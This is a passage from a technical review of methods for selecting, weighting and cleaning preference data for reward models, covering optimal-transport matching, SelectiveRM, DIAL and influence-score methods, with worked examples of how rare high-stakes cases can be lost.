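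This makes one of the paper's comparisons hard to explain. Wang and colleagues replaced optimal transport with Euclidean distance, which is also the cost function in their transport formula. By that formula, the two selection scores should be identical. Yet the Euclidean version scored 76.6 on LLaVA-Bench with best-of-n, against 82.0 for transport. The code may compute something other than the formula. If it does follow the formula, the same selection gave results 5.4 points apart, and transport's 4.8-point lead over random pairs could also be chance.

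Average distance is also a poor guide to whether a pair belongs in the training set. Suppose the target set has three equally common kinds of case, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. A candidate identical to one of them has an average distance of (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A candidate in the middle of the triangle resembles none of them, but its average distance is 0.58, so it ranks higher.

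With gradients as features, the middle may be full of pairs from which the model can learn little more. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as the model scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. If the warm-up model already scores the preferred answer five points higher, the gradient is about 1 per cent of its size when the scores are equal. Gradients with thousands of dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, which makes the shortest ones the closest to all the others. Ranking by average Euclidean distance would therefore tend to select pairs the model already ranks correctly. This is an inference from the formula, and Wang and colleagues don't report how difficult their selected pairs were.

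Rare cases do worst of all. Suppose 99 per cent of the target set is at one point and 1 per cent is at another, one unit away. The average distances are

common candidate: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

rare candidate: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

Every common candidate ranks above every rare one. If the pool has at least 20,000 common pairs, a selection of 20,000 contains no rare pairs, even though the target set contains some and the pool may hold thousands. Adding more rare examples to the target set doesn't help until they make up half of it.

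### Matching whole sets

Transport between whole sets avoids this problem because it has to account for every part of the target. *TSDS* (2024) selects data this way, with an objective that combines the total transport cost with a penalty for concentrating on near-duplicates. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) explains that each of the M target examples must send out exactly 1/M of the mass, and that the method then samples candidates in proportion to the mass they receive. In the example, the rare 1 per cent of the target sends out 1 per cent of the mass. If the pool has suitable rare pairs nearby, a selection of 20,000 would contain about 200 of them.

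*TAROT* (2024) builds the subset greedily, adding whatever most reduces the transport distance between the subset and the target. In the example, a rule like this takes 50 common pairs before a rare one, because adding a rare pair any earlier would not bring the mix closer to 1 per cent. *TAROT* also estimates how much data to select by tracking when the distance starts to rise.

Neither method can preserve a rare case that is missing from the target set. *TSDS* also warns that selection can exaggerate biases in the target examples.

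Exact matching may not be the right goal when a model has already trained on other data. In *Get more for less*, Kang, Just and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model trained on 99 per cent cats and 1 per cent dogs, which is then fine-tuned for a task split evenly between the two. Matching the task would select half cats and half dogs, but the earlier data already covered cats. The paper treats a lightly fine-tuned model as if it had trained on a mixture of old and new data. If the new data make up a tenth of that mixture, an evenly split selection raises the share of dogs from 1 to 5.9 per cent, while selecting only dogs raises it to 10.9 per cent.

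GOT-D scores each candidate example using the gradient of the transport distance, which measures how the distance between the existing data and the target would change if that candidate became slightly more common. It selects the candidates that would reduce the distance fastest. This could strongly favour rare cases. If the existing data had 0.1 per cent rare cases and the target has 1 per cent, every selected example would be a rare case. However, the calculation is valid only for small changes. If the new data made up most of the mixture, selecting only rare cases would far overshoot the target.

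Kang and colleagues used GOT-D to select unlabelled text for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. With 10,000 of these samples, they reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output by 30 per cent. The equivalent for a reward model would be to compare new preference pairs with the ones it has already trained on.

QMAC, a more recent method, selects a subset that preserves the composition of the full pool instead of moving it towards deployment. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) compares the subset with the pool through their characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by averaging waves of different frequencies over its points. In a test with four equally common task types, low frequencies responded most to missing types and high frequencies to noisy examples. QMAC also uses a quality score to filter out bad examples. A model trained on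 the 15 per cent of an image-and-text instruction dataset that QMAC selected scored 6 per cent higher on average than one trained on the whole dataset.

If the pool differs from deployment data, matching the pool does not correct the difference. The filter could also hurt performance on rare cases. The selected data had fewer points in a sparse ring around the edge, which the paper counts as an improvement. Some of those points may be bad data, but rare cases would often be at the edge too.

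None of these set-level methods has results for preference pairs. Their experiments used either unlabelled text or instruction data, which pair a prompt with one answer to imitate. For preference pairs, the methods would also need features that reflect the preference labels.

### SelectiveRM and partial transport

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, apply transport to reward models for a different purpose. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches the reward model's predictions to the labels in its own training data to find labels that look wrong. It has no target set, so the result doesn't depend on who the assistant will serve.

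SelectiveRM also works with single answers labelled good or bad, not with pairs. At each update, it considers every way of matching the label on answer i with the model's prediction for answer j, at a cost of

cost(i, j) = squared distance between the embeddings of i and j + loss(label i, prediction j).

The penalty for matching a label with a prediction is small only if their answers are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. The distance is zero when a label is matched with the prediction for its own answer, so the ordinary loss is a special case in which every label is matched that way.

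SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which must match only a set fraction κ of the mass, whereas ordinary transport would have to match every label, including the wrong ones. With κ at 0.8, the solver leaves the 20 per cent with the highest transport cost unmatched, and the model trains only on the matched labels in that update. The next update repeats the calculation with the new predictions.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets after flipping 20 per cent of the training labels. They trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model and measured its mean squared error against unaltered test labels.

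| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| ILDE, an existing method for noisy labels | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport without embedding distances | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE was small, and ILDE had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer. Most of the improvement comes from being able to discard labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, partial transport without embedding distances accounted for 0.027 of the 0.032 total reduction in error.

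The best quota was close to the share of labels that were correct. A higher quota forces the model to fit some wrong labels, and a lower one discards correct labels. Since developers don't know what share of labels is wrong, Pan and colleagues estimated it with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that may be wrong.

They also proved a bound on the model's loss against the true labels:

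true loss on the matched answers ≤ partial transport cost + label noise among the matched answers.

The bound does not cover the discarded answers, where any harm to rare cases would occur. Both sides of the bound also count only the matched mass, so lowering the quota automatically shrinks them, and a quota near zero would give a nearly perfect bound for a useless model. The proof assumes a symmetric, bounded loss, but the experiments use cross-entropy, which is neither symmetric nor bounded.

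For the safety tests, Pan and colleagues trained two policies against reward models fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF, then attacked the policies with jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of responses that another language model judged safe.

| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 72.7% | 21.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SelectiveRM | 74.5% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
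| LLaMA2 7B, ordinary | 95.3% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA2 7B, SelectiveRM | 96.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |

All six comparisons favour SelectiveRM, but most of the gains are modest. For Qwen on HarmBench, the gain is 36 responses out of 2,000. The judge's instructions counted refusals as safe, and the tests had no harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from a policy that refuses more requests of every kind.

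### Would a rare case look like noise?

SelectiveRM treats a label as suspicious if it disagrees with the model's predictions for that answer and similar ones. A correct label on a rare case can also disagree with those predictions, so SelectiveRM may treat it as suspicious too. No published experiment tests this, so it remains an inference from the algorithm.

Suppose a batch of 500 answers contains 399 ordinary answers with correct labels, 100 ordinary answers with flipped labels, and one rare, dangerous answer with a correct label. The model has learned the ordinary cases and gives their true labels a probability of 90 per cent. It hasn't learned the rare case and gives its true label only 10 per cent. Suppose also that answers of different kinds are too far apart in the embedding space to be worth matching.

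The correct ordinary labels each have a transport cost of about 0.11, while the flipped labels and the rare label each have a cost of 2.30. With a quota of 0.8, the solver matches 400 answers' worth of mass. The 399 correct ordinary labels take up all but one answer's worth, which leaves one place for the 100 flipped labels and the rare one. Because those 101 labels have the same cost, the solver would discard the rare label about 99 times out of 100.

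A rare example that has been excluded once will probably stay excluded. The model doesn't train on its label and has no similar answers to learn from, so its transport cost is just as high at the next update. Larger batches help little. If such a case occurs once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 512 that contains one has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing another.

A rare label's isolation becomes a problem when the model has learned the common cases but not the rare one, and models usually learn common cases first. An answer can always be matched to its own prediction at zero distance, so if the model predicts the rare label correctly, the label is easy to match and stays in the data. At the start of training, when the model gives every label a probability of about 50 per cent, the rare label is no harder to match than any other.

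A rare case with many close neighbours can fare just as badly. A question about a lethal combination of medicines may sit among hundreds of questions about harmless combinations. If raters marked reassuring answers as good for the harmless combinations and bad for the lethal one, the lethal case's label conflicts with its neighbours' labels, and SelectiveRM uses such conflicts to identify errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are.

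The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because they flipped labels at random and measured average error. A direct test would add a small group of rare, correctly labelled answers and count how many the solver discards. Developers could also exempt known high-stakes cases from the quota.

### What the flagged labels in HH-RLHF mean

Before their main experiments, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 labels (38.97 per cent) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It also flagged 47.77 per cent of the labels in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, and between 1.44 and 6.09 per cent in each of the other three datasets.

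Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and those predictions may be wrong, so the 39 per cent of HH-RLHF labels it flagged are not necessarily all errors. Pathmanathan and Huang's reward model agreed with only about 63 per cent of the preferences in the same collection, so the 39 per cent may mostly reflect how hard these preferences are to predict.

The format probably inflated the figure too. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, while the other three datasets have ratings for individual answers. Cleanlab needs one label per answer, and 321,600 is exactly twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set. This suggests Pan and colleagues labelled every preferred answer good and every rejected answer bad. If a rater chose the less harmful of two harmful answers, the comparison would be correct, but the "good" label on the chosen answer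 would look like an error.

Raters also disagree for legitimate reasons. A developer who followed the rule for setting the quota would leave about 39 per cent of HH-RLHF out of each update, including any minority judgements that the model couldn't predict. For training, Pan and colleagues chose the three datasets with few flagged labels rather than HH-RLHF and added the noise themselves, so their results don't show what discarding so much of a real comparison dataset would do.

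### DIAL: moving the representations instead of choosing the data

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, keep all the training pairs and change how the model represents them. Their method, DIAL, needs labelled pairs from a source, such as English, and unlabelled prompts and answers from a target, such as Korean. It trains the reward model to represent source and target answers similarly, in the hope that what it learns about preferences in English will also apply in Korean.

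DIAL adds two outputs to a language model, the usual reward and a critic. The reward output is trained on the source pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The critic assigns each representation a number and is trained to make the average for the source as far above the average for the target as possible. A penalty discourages the critic's output from changing by more than one unit per unit of distance. Under that limit, the largest possible gap between the averages equals the Wasserstein distance. The language model is trained to adjust its representations to close the gap. Wu and Choudhury justify this with a version of the Wasserstein bound on deployment loss.

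They tested four kinds of transfer with a two-billion-parameter model.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean text to noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short argument fragments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

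In the translation test, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the target languages. In the essay test, it closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that also trained the model to write the preferred answers did slightly better, at 0.562. DIAL therefore seems to work best when source and target differ in surface form but share the same standard for a good answer.

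DIAL can also update the reward model as the policy changes. After each round of policy training, Wu and Choudhury sampled new answers, treated them as the unlabelled target, and adapted the reward model again. They used XSTest, a set of potentially harmful questions, some of which the assistant should answer and others it should refuse. Over three random seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. Unlike the tests of SelectiveRM, this one penalises needless refusal.

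However, similar representations don't guarantee that the right things have been aligned. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the model must pick the odd one out. If the odd item is a vegetable among fruit in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target, the model can align fruit with vegetables and still learn the useless rule "not fruit".

A difference in how often dangerous answers occur could cause a similar error. Suppose 10 per cent of source answers are dangerous but only 1 per cent of target answers are. If the two sets of representations match perfectly, 10 per cent of the target answers must have the same representations as dangerous source answers. At least nine tenths of those target answers are harmless, but the reward model will score them as if they were dangerous. If dangerous answers are more common in the target, some of them must have the same representations as harmless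 source answers and get high scores. Wu and Choudhury's translation test would not have exposed this error, because translating a dataset doesn't change the proportion of each kind of answer.

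## Retraining experiments with influence-based selection

Influence scores rank preference pairs by their estimated effect on the target loss, not by their similarity to the target set. A pair about cooking can therefore score well for a medical target set if it trains the reward model to favor a quality that the preferred medical responses also have.

### From extra weight to a score

Let θ stand for all of a reward model's parameters, and suppose that training has found the values that minimise the average loss on the training pairs. At that point the gradient of the average loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, is zero. Giving pair i a small extra weight ε shifts the minimum by some small amount Δ, to the point where the two gradients cancel:

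HΔ + ε g_i ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of pair i's own loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and HΔ is how much the average gradient changes when the parameters move by Δ. If G is the average gradient of the loss on the target set, the move changes the target loss by G · Δ. For each unit of extra weight, the target loss therefore falls by

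influence score = G · H⁻¹ g_i.

With this sign convention, positive scores mark helpful pairs and negative scores mark harmful ones. Min and colleagues use the opposite sign, as does *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025), so their highest-scoring pairs are the most harmful. Every score below follows the first convention, even where the original paper used the opposite one.

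For a preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss gives the gradient a simple form. Let m be the margin by which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, and let d be the gradient of the preferred answer's score minus that of the rejected answer's score. Then

g = −(1 − σ(m)) × d.

The score is large when the model is still unsure about both the training pair and the target pairs, and would have to change in the same direction to fix both. A wrong label produces a larger gradient than a correct one, unless the model has already memorised the wrong label. For example, if the model correctly scores one answer two points above the other, the factor 1 − σ(m) is 0.12 for a correct label. For a swapped label, the margin m is −2, so the factor is 0.88, about seven times as large, and the gradient points the opposite way.

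The earlier example with one length parameter shows that the formula is accurate when a single pair is deleted. In the pool of 10,000 chat and coding pairs, raters chose the longer answer 65 per cent of the time, while in deployment they would choose it 45 per cent of the time. The target gradient is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 and the Hessian is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. A pair in which the longer answer won has a gradient of 0.65 − 1 = −0.35, so its score is 0.20 × (−0.35) / 0.2275 = −0.31. A pair in which the shorter answer won scores +0.57. Deleting one pair in which the longer answer won and retraining lowers the target loss by 0.000031, as the formula predicts (0.31 divided by 10,000).

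All 6,500 pairs in which the longer answer won have the same negative influence score, but the best number to delete is about 3,640. If all of them were deleted, the reward model's predicted probability that the shorter answer wins would approach 1 as training continued, and its loss on the target set would grow without limit. An influence score gives the effect of a small step from the current model, so it doesn't show how many pairs to delete.

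### Approximating the Hessian

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. When thousands of pairs already constrain a parameter, the loss curves steeply and one more pair hardly moves it, whereas the same gradient would move it much further if the loss were flat. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, a gradient of the same size moves the model 100 times as far along the second.

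The Hessian of a full language model is too large to compute. Min and colleagues train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the network, but the adapter still has 42 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. A network that has not fully converged can also have directions with zero or negative curvature, where the inverse is undefined or meaningless. Researchers therefore use damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

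Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use conjugate gradient, a method that finds x = (H + λI)⁻¹G without ever writing H down. The required x is also the minimum of

½ x · (H + λI)x − G · x,

and each step towards that minimum needs only the product of H with one vector, which two backward passes through the network can supply. They solve this problem once for each target pair, take the dot product of the solution with every training gradient, and average the results over the target set. Each step estimates the product from a fresh batch of 20 training pairs, which keeps the cost down but means that successive steps are solving slightly different problems.

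DataInf, which Min and colleagues use, replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. Each training pair with gradient v contributes one matrix that has a known inverse, which gives

H⁻¹ ≈ average over training pairs of (1/λ) × [I − v vᵀ / (λ + v · v)].

Every term in the score is then a dot product between gradients. The swap is approximate. For the numbers 1 and 3, for example, the inverse of the average is 0.5, while the average of the inverses is 0.67. The worst-case error grows with the size of the network's layers. Min and colleagues also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which roughly preserves the dot products. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and scoring the pairs then took 92 seconds.

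Gradient similarity takes the least computation. It treats H as the identity matrix, so the score is just G · g_i. More elaborate methods can give similar scores, because damping outweighs any curvature well below λ and they then scale all the flat directions almost equally. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that this happens in most directions of a large fine-tuned model. In their tests, methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results.

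### Finding biased labels

In the tests described earlier, Min and colleagues flipped 6.56 per cent of the 15,000 labels to favour longer answers in one set, and 4.17 per cent to favour flattering answers in another. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter reward model on each altered set, then scored every pair against the matching target set.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted pair scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one, with guessing at 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, while detectors based on distance from the target examples or on the model's uncertainty reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also beat GPT-4o's direct judgement of which answer was better, by 5.3 per cent for length and 14.8 per cent for flattery.

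An AUC of 0.80 still allows many false alarms when bad labels are uncommon. At that AUC, a threshold could catch 70 per cent of the 984 planted pairs (about 690) while also flagging 25 per cent of the untouched ones (about 3,500). Some of those false alarms would be real mistakes by the original raters, so the planted test somewhat understates how well the method works.

A second test used Anthropic's original labels, unaltered. Human annotators re-examined 100 random pairs and the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence scores on the short-answer target set.

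| Pairs examined | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is good evidence that influence scores can direct reviewers to errors, but it gives little support for deleting pairs automatically, since 38 of the 100 labels were right. Min and colleagues also flipped the labels of harmful-scoring pairs in the planted datasets and retrained, which raised accuracy on the two target sets. However, they had used the same target sets to choose which labels to flip, so this improvement does not establish that the reward model got better for users.

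As few as 50 target pairs were enough for accurate detection, but accuracy depended on where the pairs came from. With a target set from HelpSteer2, another public dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620, barely above that of the simpler detectors. Min and colleagues conclude that the target set should closely match the training distribution. This is a problem for a developer adapting an old pool to a new deployment, because the mismatch that makes selection necessary also seems to make the scores less accurate.

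### Alice's priorities and Bob's labels

Another of their experiments changed the labeller instead of the dataset. HelpSteer2 includes human ratings of each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who adds up these ratings with weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 and prefers the answer with the higher total. A second simulated labeller, Bob, uses worse weights. Alice labels only 432 pairs, which form the target set, and Bob labels the 8,218 pairs used to train the reward model.

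Suppose one answer is a point more correct and the other is two points more verbose. Alice prefers the first by 1.04 + 2 × 0.33 = 1.70. If Bob had a weight of +0.6 for verbosity and his other weights matched Alice's, he would prefer the second by 0.16. A reward model trained on thousands of labels like his would learn to score padded answers higher.

Bob adjusts his weights without seeing Alice's. Influence scores sort his pairs into those that help and those that harm the reward model on Alice's set. A support vector machine (a standard classifier) then finds the weights for the four ratings that best separate the two groups, and Bob adopts them. His agreement with Alice's labels rose by 15.8 points, and the cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45. Using distance-based scores instead lowered both.

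The reward model's accuracy on Alice's pairs rose by only 2.2 points, or about ten pairs, so most of the improvement in Bob's labels did not carry over to it. Alice and Bob also differ only in how they combine ratings, whereas real labellers would disagree about the ratings themselves, such as how correct an answer is. The experiment still shows that a small target set can change the standard behind a much larger set of labels, in this case a few hundred of Alice's judgements and thousands of Bob's. The procedure would have worked the same way if Alice had been the one with bad priorities.

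### Removing the worst tenth

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran the most direct retraining test on a reward model. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the TL;DR dataset and scored each pair against 100 random target pairs. They then removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint. To save computation, they left out the posts being summarized, so the reward model could learn what a good summary looks like but not whether it was accurate.

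Removing 10 per cent of the pairs gave the best result, raising test accuracy by 1.5 points over training on everything. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy between 50 and 70 per cent is about three points, and the authors state that the gain is not statistically significant. They report that choosing the 10 per cent by influence score worked better than the other selection methods. Removing 15 per cent left accuracy roughly unchanged, so the method may at least reduce the amount of training needed.

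Gradient similarity was better than conjugate gradient at identifying helpful pairs but worse at identifying harmful ones. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30 per cent of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, accuracy fell to chance, compared with about 56 per cent when they used conjugate gradient to choose the pairs. But removing the pairs that gradient similarity rated most harmful worked about as well as removing pairs at random. They suggest that curvature matters more around harmful pairs because a wrong label contradicts what the model has already learned from many other pairs.

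That explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their results. The two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst and hardly at all about which were best. If their lists of harmful pairs are nearly the same, removing either list should have nearly the same effect, so noise may account for much of the difference. The target pairs also came from the same dataset as the pool, so the experiment tests cleaning a dataset and doesn't show whether influence scores can adapt one to a different deployment distribution.

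### When the highest scores do not train best

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on pairs from the middle of the influence ranking worked better than training on the highest-scoring pairs, even though positive scores are supposed to mark helpful pairs. They used DPO and a related method, SLiC, so they did not train a separate reward model, but the DPO loss has the same logistic form as the usual reward-model loss.

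The experiments used two small language models trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Each pair was scored by gradient similarity to 3,000 target pairs, and the ranking was split into thirds. Training then continued on each third alone, and the results were evaluated on 300 held-out pairs. With the lowest third, the held-out loss rose and the model came to favour the rejected answers on average. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily. With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing.

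Zhang and colleagues attribute the last result to overfitting, since a target set of subjective judgements is only a rough guide to what people prefer. The length example produces the same pattern without any noise in the target set. The shorter answer won in all its highest-scoring pairs. Training on those pairs alone lowers the target loss until the model predicts 45 per cent for the longer answer. Further training raises the loss again, but the average margin on the target set keeps growing because slightly more than half of its pairs favour the shorter answer. Keeping some pairs with middling scores stops the model from moving too far in one direction.

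The resulting rule, truncated influence, discards both ends of the ranking. Scoring just 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours for a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues built a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines two measures of each pair, the drop in its loss when a copy of the model trains on the target set and the margin by which the current model already prefers the chosen answer. It keeps the pairs in the middle range on both. Its selections overlapped 70 to 78 per cent with those of truncated influence.

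The main results come from this substitute. Across five models, two training methods and four benchmarks, training on 50 to 64 per cent of the data raised the win rate by an average of 13.58 per cent over training on all of it. That figure appears to be relative to the full-data win rate, and the average difference in the published results is about nine percentage points. The table shows results for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Each win rate is the share of prompts on which a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

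| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 78.4 | 73.8 |
| Random 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| 64% chosen by an outside reward model | 82.7 | 83.8 | 76.9 |
| 64% chosen by the substitute score | 84.0 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Only the pairs that the substitute dropped | 64.3 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

Random subsets did slightly worse than the full dataset, so the gain does not come from training on less data. On UltraFeedback, however, the outside reward model did nearly as well without considering influence. The slower scores also leave out the Hessian, and Zhang and colleagues retrained with them only on the smallest model (410 million parameters), where the two selections performed about equally.

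They also found that a pair's usefulness depends on the model. Selections for different models overlapped only partly, and they agreed more within a model family than between families. Filtering by GPT-4 scores, which don't take into account the model being trained, lowered one win rate for Qwen3 8B from 62.1 to 52.2 per cent. This would make it risky to publish one cleaned preference dataset for everyone. For instruction data, however, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *LESS* that data selected with a small model also worked well for training larger models and models from other families.

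### What averaging does to a rare case

All these experiments compare a training pair with the average gradient of the target set. Suppose that a target set of 1,000 pairs has 990 ordinary ones with a gradient of (1, 0) and 10 dangerous ones with a gradient of (0, 1). Their average is (0.99, 0.01). With gradient similarity, a training pair that helps only on the dangerous case, with a gradient of (0, 1), scores

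0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

A pair with a gradient of (0.2, −1) helps slightly on ordinary cases and does serious damage on the dangerous one. It scores

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.188.

The damaging pair ranks far above the protective one. Cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, changes the two scores only to 0.010 and 0.186. Both scores are correct for the average loss, which does not account for harm.

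Leaving out the Hessian makes the problem worse. If dangerous pairs are also about 1 per cent of the training data, the loss curves about 100 times less in their direction, because few pairs constrain that part of the model. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the full formula ranks the pairs correctly, scoring the protective pair 1 and the damaging pair −0.80. A damping constant of 0.1 changes the scores to 0.091 and 0.089, so the damaging pair looks helpful again. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, but they suggest that the approximations that make influence scores practical to compute cause the largest errors on rare cases.

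LESS, by Xia and colleagues, averages the target gradients separately for each subtask, such as each language in a multilingual test, rather than taking a single average. It then gives each training example its best score on any subtask. The table applies this method to the example, with a stricter rule that takes the worst score instead.

| Training pair | Gradient | Averaged target | Best subgroup, as in LESS | Worst subgroup |
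|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on ordinary cases | (1, 0) | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Helps on dangerous cases | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Helps a little on both | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps on ordinary cases, harms on dangerous ones | (0.2, −1) | 0.188 | 0.2 | −1 |

Taking the best score ranks the protective pair equal to the best ordinary one. It doesn't penalise the damaging pair, which keeps a positive score and could still enter the dataset if the pool has too few better candidates. The worst-subgroup rule excludes that pair but undervalues specialised pairs, giving zero to one that helps greatly on one group and does nothing for the other. A developer could combine the two rules by ranking pairs on their best score and rejecting any whose worst score is clearly negative. With any of these rules, someone must first identify the dangerous pairs in the target set.

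*PRISM* (2026) replaces the equal average differently, weighting each target example by how strongly the model currently prefers the wanted response. Those weights depend on the model's preferences, not on the harm a mistake would do, so *PRISM* could raise or lower the weight of a rare dangerous case.

### LESS and its successors

LESS starts from a single training step instead of a fully trained model. A step on example z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η g_z, so the target loss falls by about η G · g_z. Summing this over several checkpoints gives a score that needs no Hessian. Xia and colleagues adapted the score to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, and used cosine similarity because short answers have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate. They took their checkpoints from a brief warm-up on a random 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 instruction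 examples. Training on the top-scoring 5 per cent often beat training on the whole pool.

The results of LESS depend heavily on the warm-up data. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS six times with different warm-up data in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, keeping the pool, the target set and the scoring rule fixed. Any two runs shared between 7 and 67 per cent of their top 500 examples. After retraining, scores on TyDiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, ranged from 57.35 to 62.57. Training on the whole pool gave 62.25, so selection with an unlucky warm-up could do worse than no selection.

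Their alternative, TACS, warms up the model on the target set and ranks each candidate by the fraction by which its loss falls during the warmup. This resembles one half of the substitute for truncated influence. TACS needs no candidate gradients, and its selection step used 69 per cent less computation than that of LESS. Averaged over four pools, it scored 60.9 on TyDiQA, against 59.7 for LESS and 48.1 for random selection. On the other two tests, which covered general knowledge and reasoning, all the methods scored within about a point of random selection, and none beat the model before any training.

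If the warm-up on the target set is short, selection again neglects rare cases. In a simplified linear model, the same paper proves that a warm-up path of length τ learns a fraction 1 − e^(−hτ) of what there is to learn from the target set in a direction with curvature h. If an ordinary direction has curvature 1 and a rare one has curvature 0.01, a path of length 3 learns 95 per cent of the ordinary direction and 3 per cent of the rare one. The loss on candidates that would help with the rare case hardly changes along such a path, so those candidates rank low. A longer path would help, but the model could memorise a small target set.

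*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for influence-based selection by using only the gradient of the network's last layer, which can be calculated from a forward pass without backpropagation. This took 9.7 times fewer operations than LESS for fine-tuning and 3.0 times fewer than full gradients for reinforcement learning. Across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, models trained on LESSER's selections differed in score by an average of 1.3 points from models trained on LESS's selections and 2.6 points from models trained on random selections. LESSER and LESS ranked individual examples differently but chose batches whose combined gradients pointed in broadly similar directions.

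For fine-tuning, LESSER goes through the target examples in turn and selects the best remaining candidate for each. In the running example, the ten dangerous pairs would determine 1 per cent of the selection, which is their share of the target set and much more than they would determine with an averaged gradient. A reward model's last layer produces one score, so the equivalent gradient for a preference pair would be the difference between the network's final representations of the two answers, multiplied by 1 − σ(m). Calculating it would take very little compute, but the experiments covered only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the choice of a teacher model for distillation.

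In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) choose problems for reinforcement learning. They recompute the target gradient as the policy changes, because fixed scores would go out of date. In one test, they replaced the rewards on half of the training problems with coin flips. These corrupted problems made up 17.8 per cent of GradAlign's first selection, rising to 29.9 per cent by step 100. Average accuracy on held-out mathematics tests was 44.4 per cent, against 37.2 per cent for random selection. In another test, number puzzles made up 12 per cent of the pool but 93 per cent of the first selection. Final accuracy on the puzzles was 34.0 per cent, against 10.4 per cent for random selection.

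This shows that gradients can find a minority in the pool when the target set consists entirely of that minority. It doesn't show that they protect a minority within the target set, because GradAlign also averages the target gradients. The method adds about 65 per cent to the cost of training, and its authors warn that an unrepresentative target set would steer selection towards the wrong problems. All the tests used reasoning problems whose answers a judge could mark right or wrong. None of these three successors to LESS has results for reward models.

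### How far to trust influence estimates

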